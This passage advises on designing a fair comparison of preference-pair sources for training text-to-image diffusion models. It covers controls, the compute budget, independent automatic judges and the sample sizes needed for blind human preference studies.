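All four should use the same prompts, number of pairs, starting model, loss and schedule for updating the reference model. The best learning rate may differ between sources, so each should get an equally thorough search for settings, using a separate set of prompts. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

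The computing budget needs more thought, because generating fresh images takes far more compute than reusing stored ones. Comparing sources with an equal number of pairs shows which pairs improve the policy more, while comparing them with equal GPU time shows which source is the better use of a team's money. Both comparisons are useful, and they may favour different sources.

Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. Training on randomly labelled pairs, as in the Syn-Pic and inpainting experiments, shows how much a policy improves without any useful ranking. SFT on only the preferred images shows how much it improves by imitating them.

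The team should choose its judges before training, exclude any that labelled or filtered the pairs, and check what data the rest were trained on. The reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* was trained on recent leaderboard votes instead of Pick-a-Pic, so it would be more independent of the older datasets. But it doesn't explicitly measure whether an image follows the prompt, so the team would also need a test such as GenEval. Each diffusion model should produce one image per prompt, with no selection afterwards.

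People should then compare the images without knowing which model made them. The number of prompts determines how small a difference such a study can detect. With one independent judgment per prompt and no ties, a study needs about 780 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% for one model, and about 190 prompts if the true preference is 60%. With 60 prompts, as in the RealAlign study, the true preference would have to be about 68% to have the same chance of being detected.

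The wording of the question also affects rankings. In the study by Mannering and colleagues, attractiveness still influenced rankings when people judged fidelity and quality, but less than when they judged aesthetic preference. It would help to ask about image quality and the match with the prompt separately, and to report separate results for prompts with and without people.
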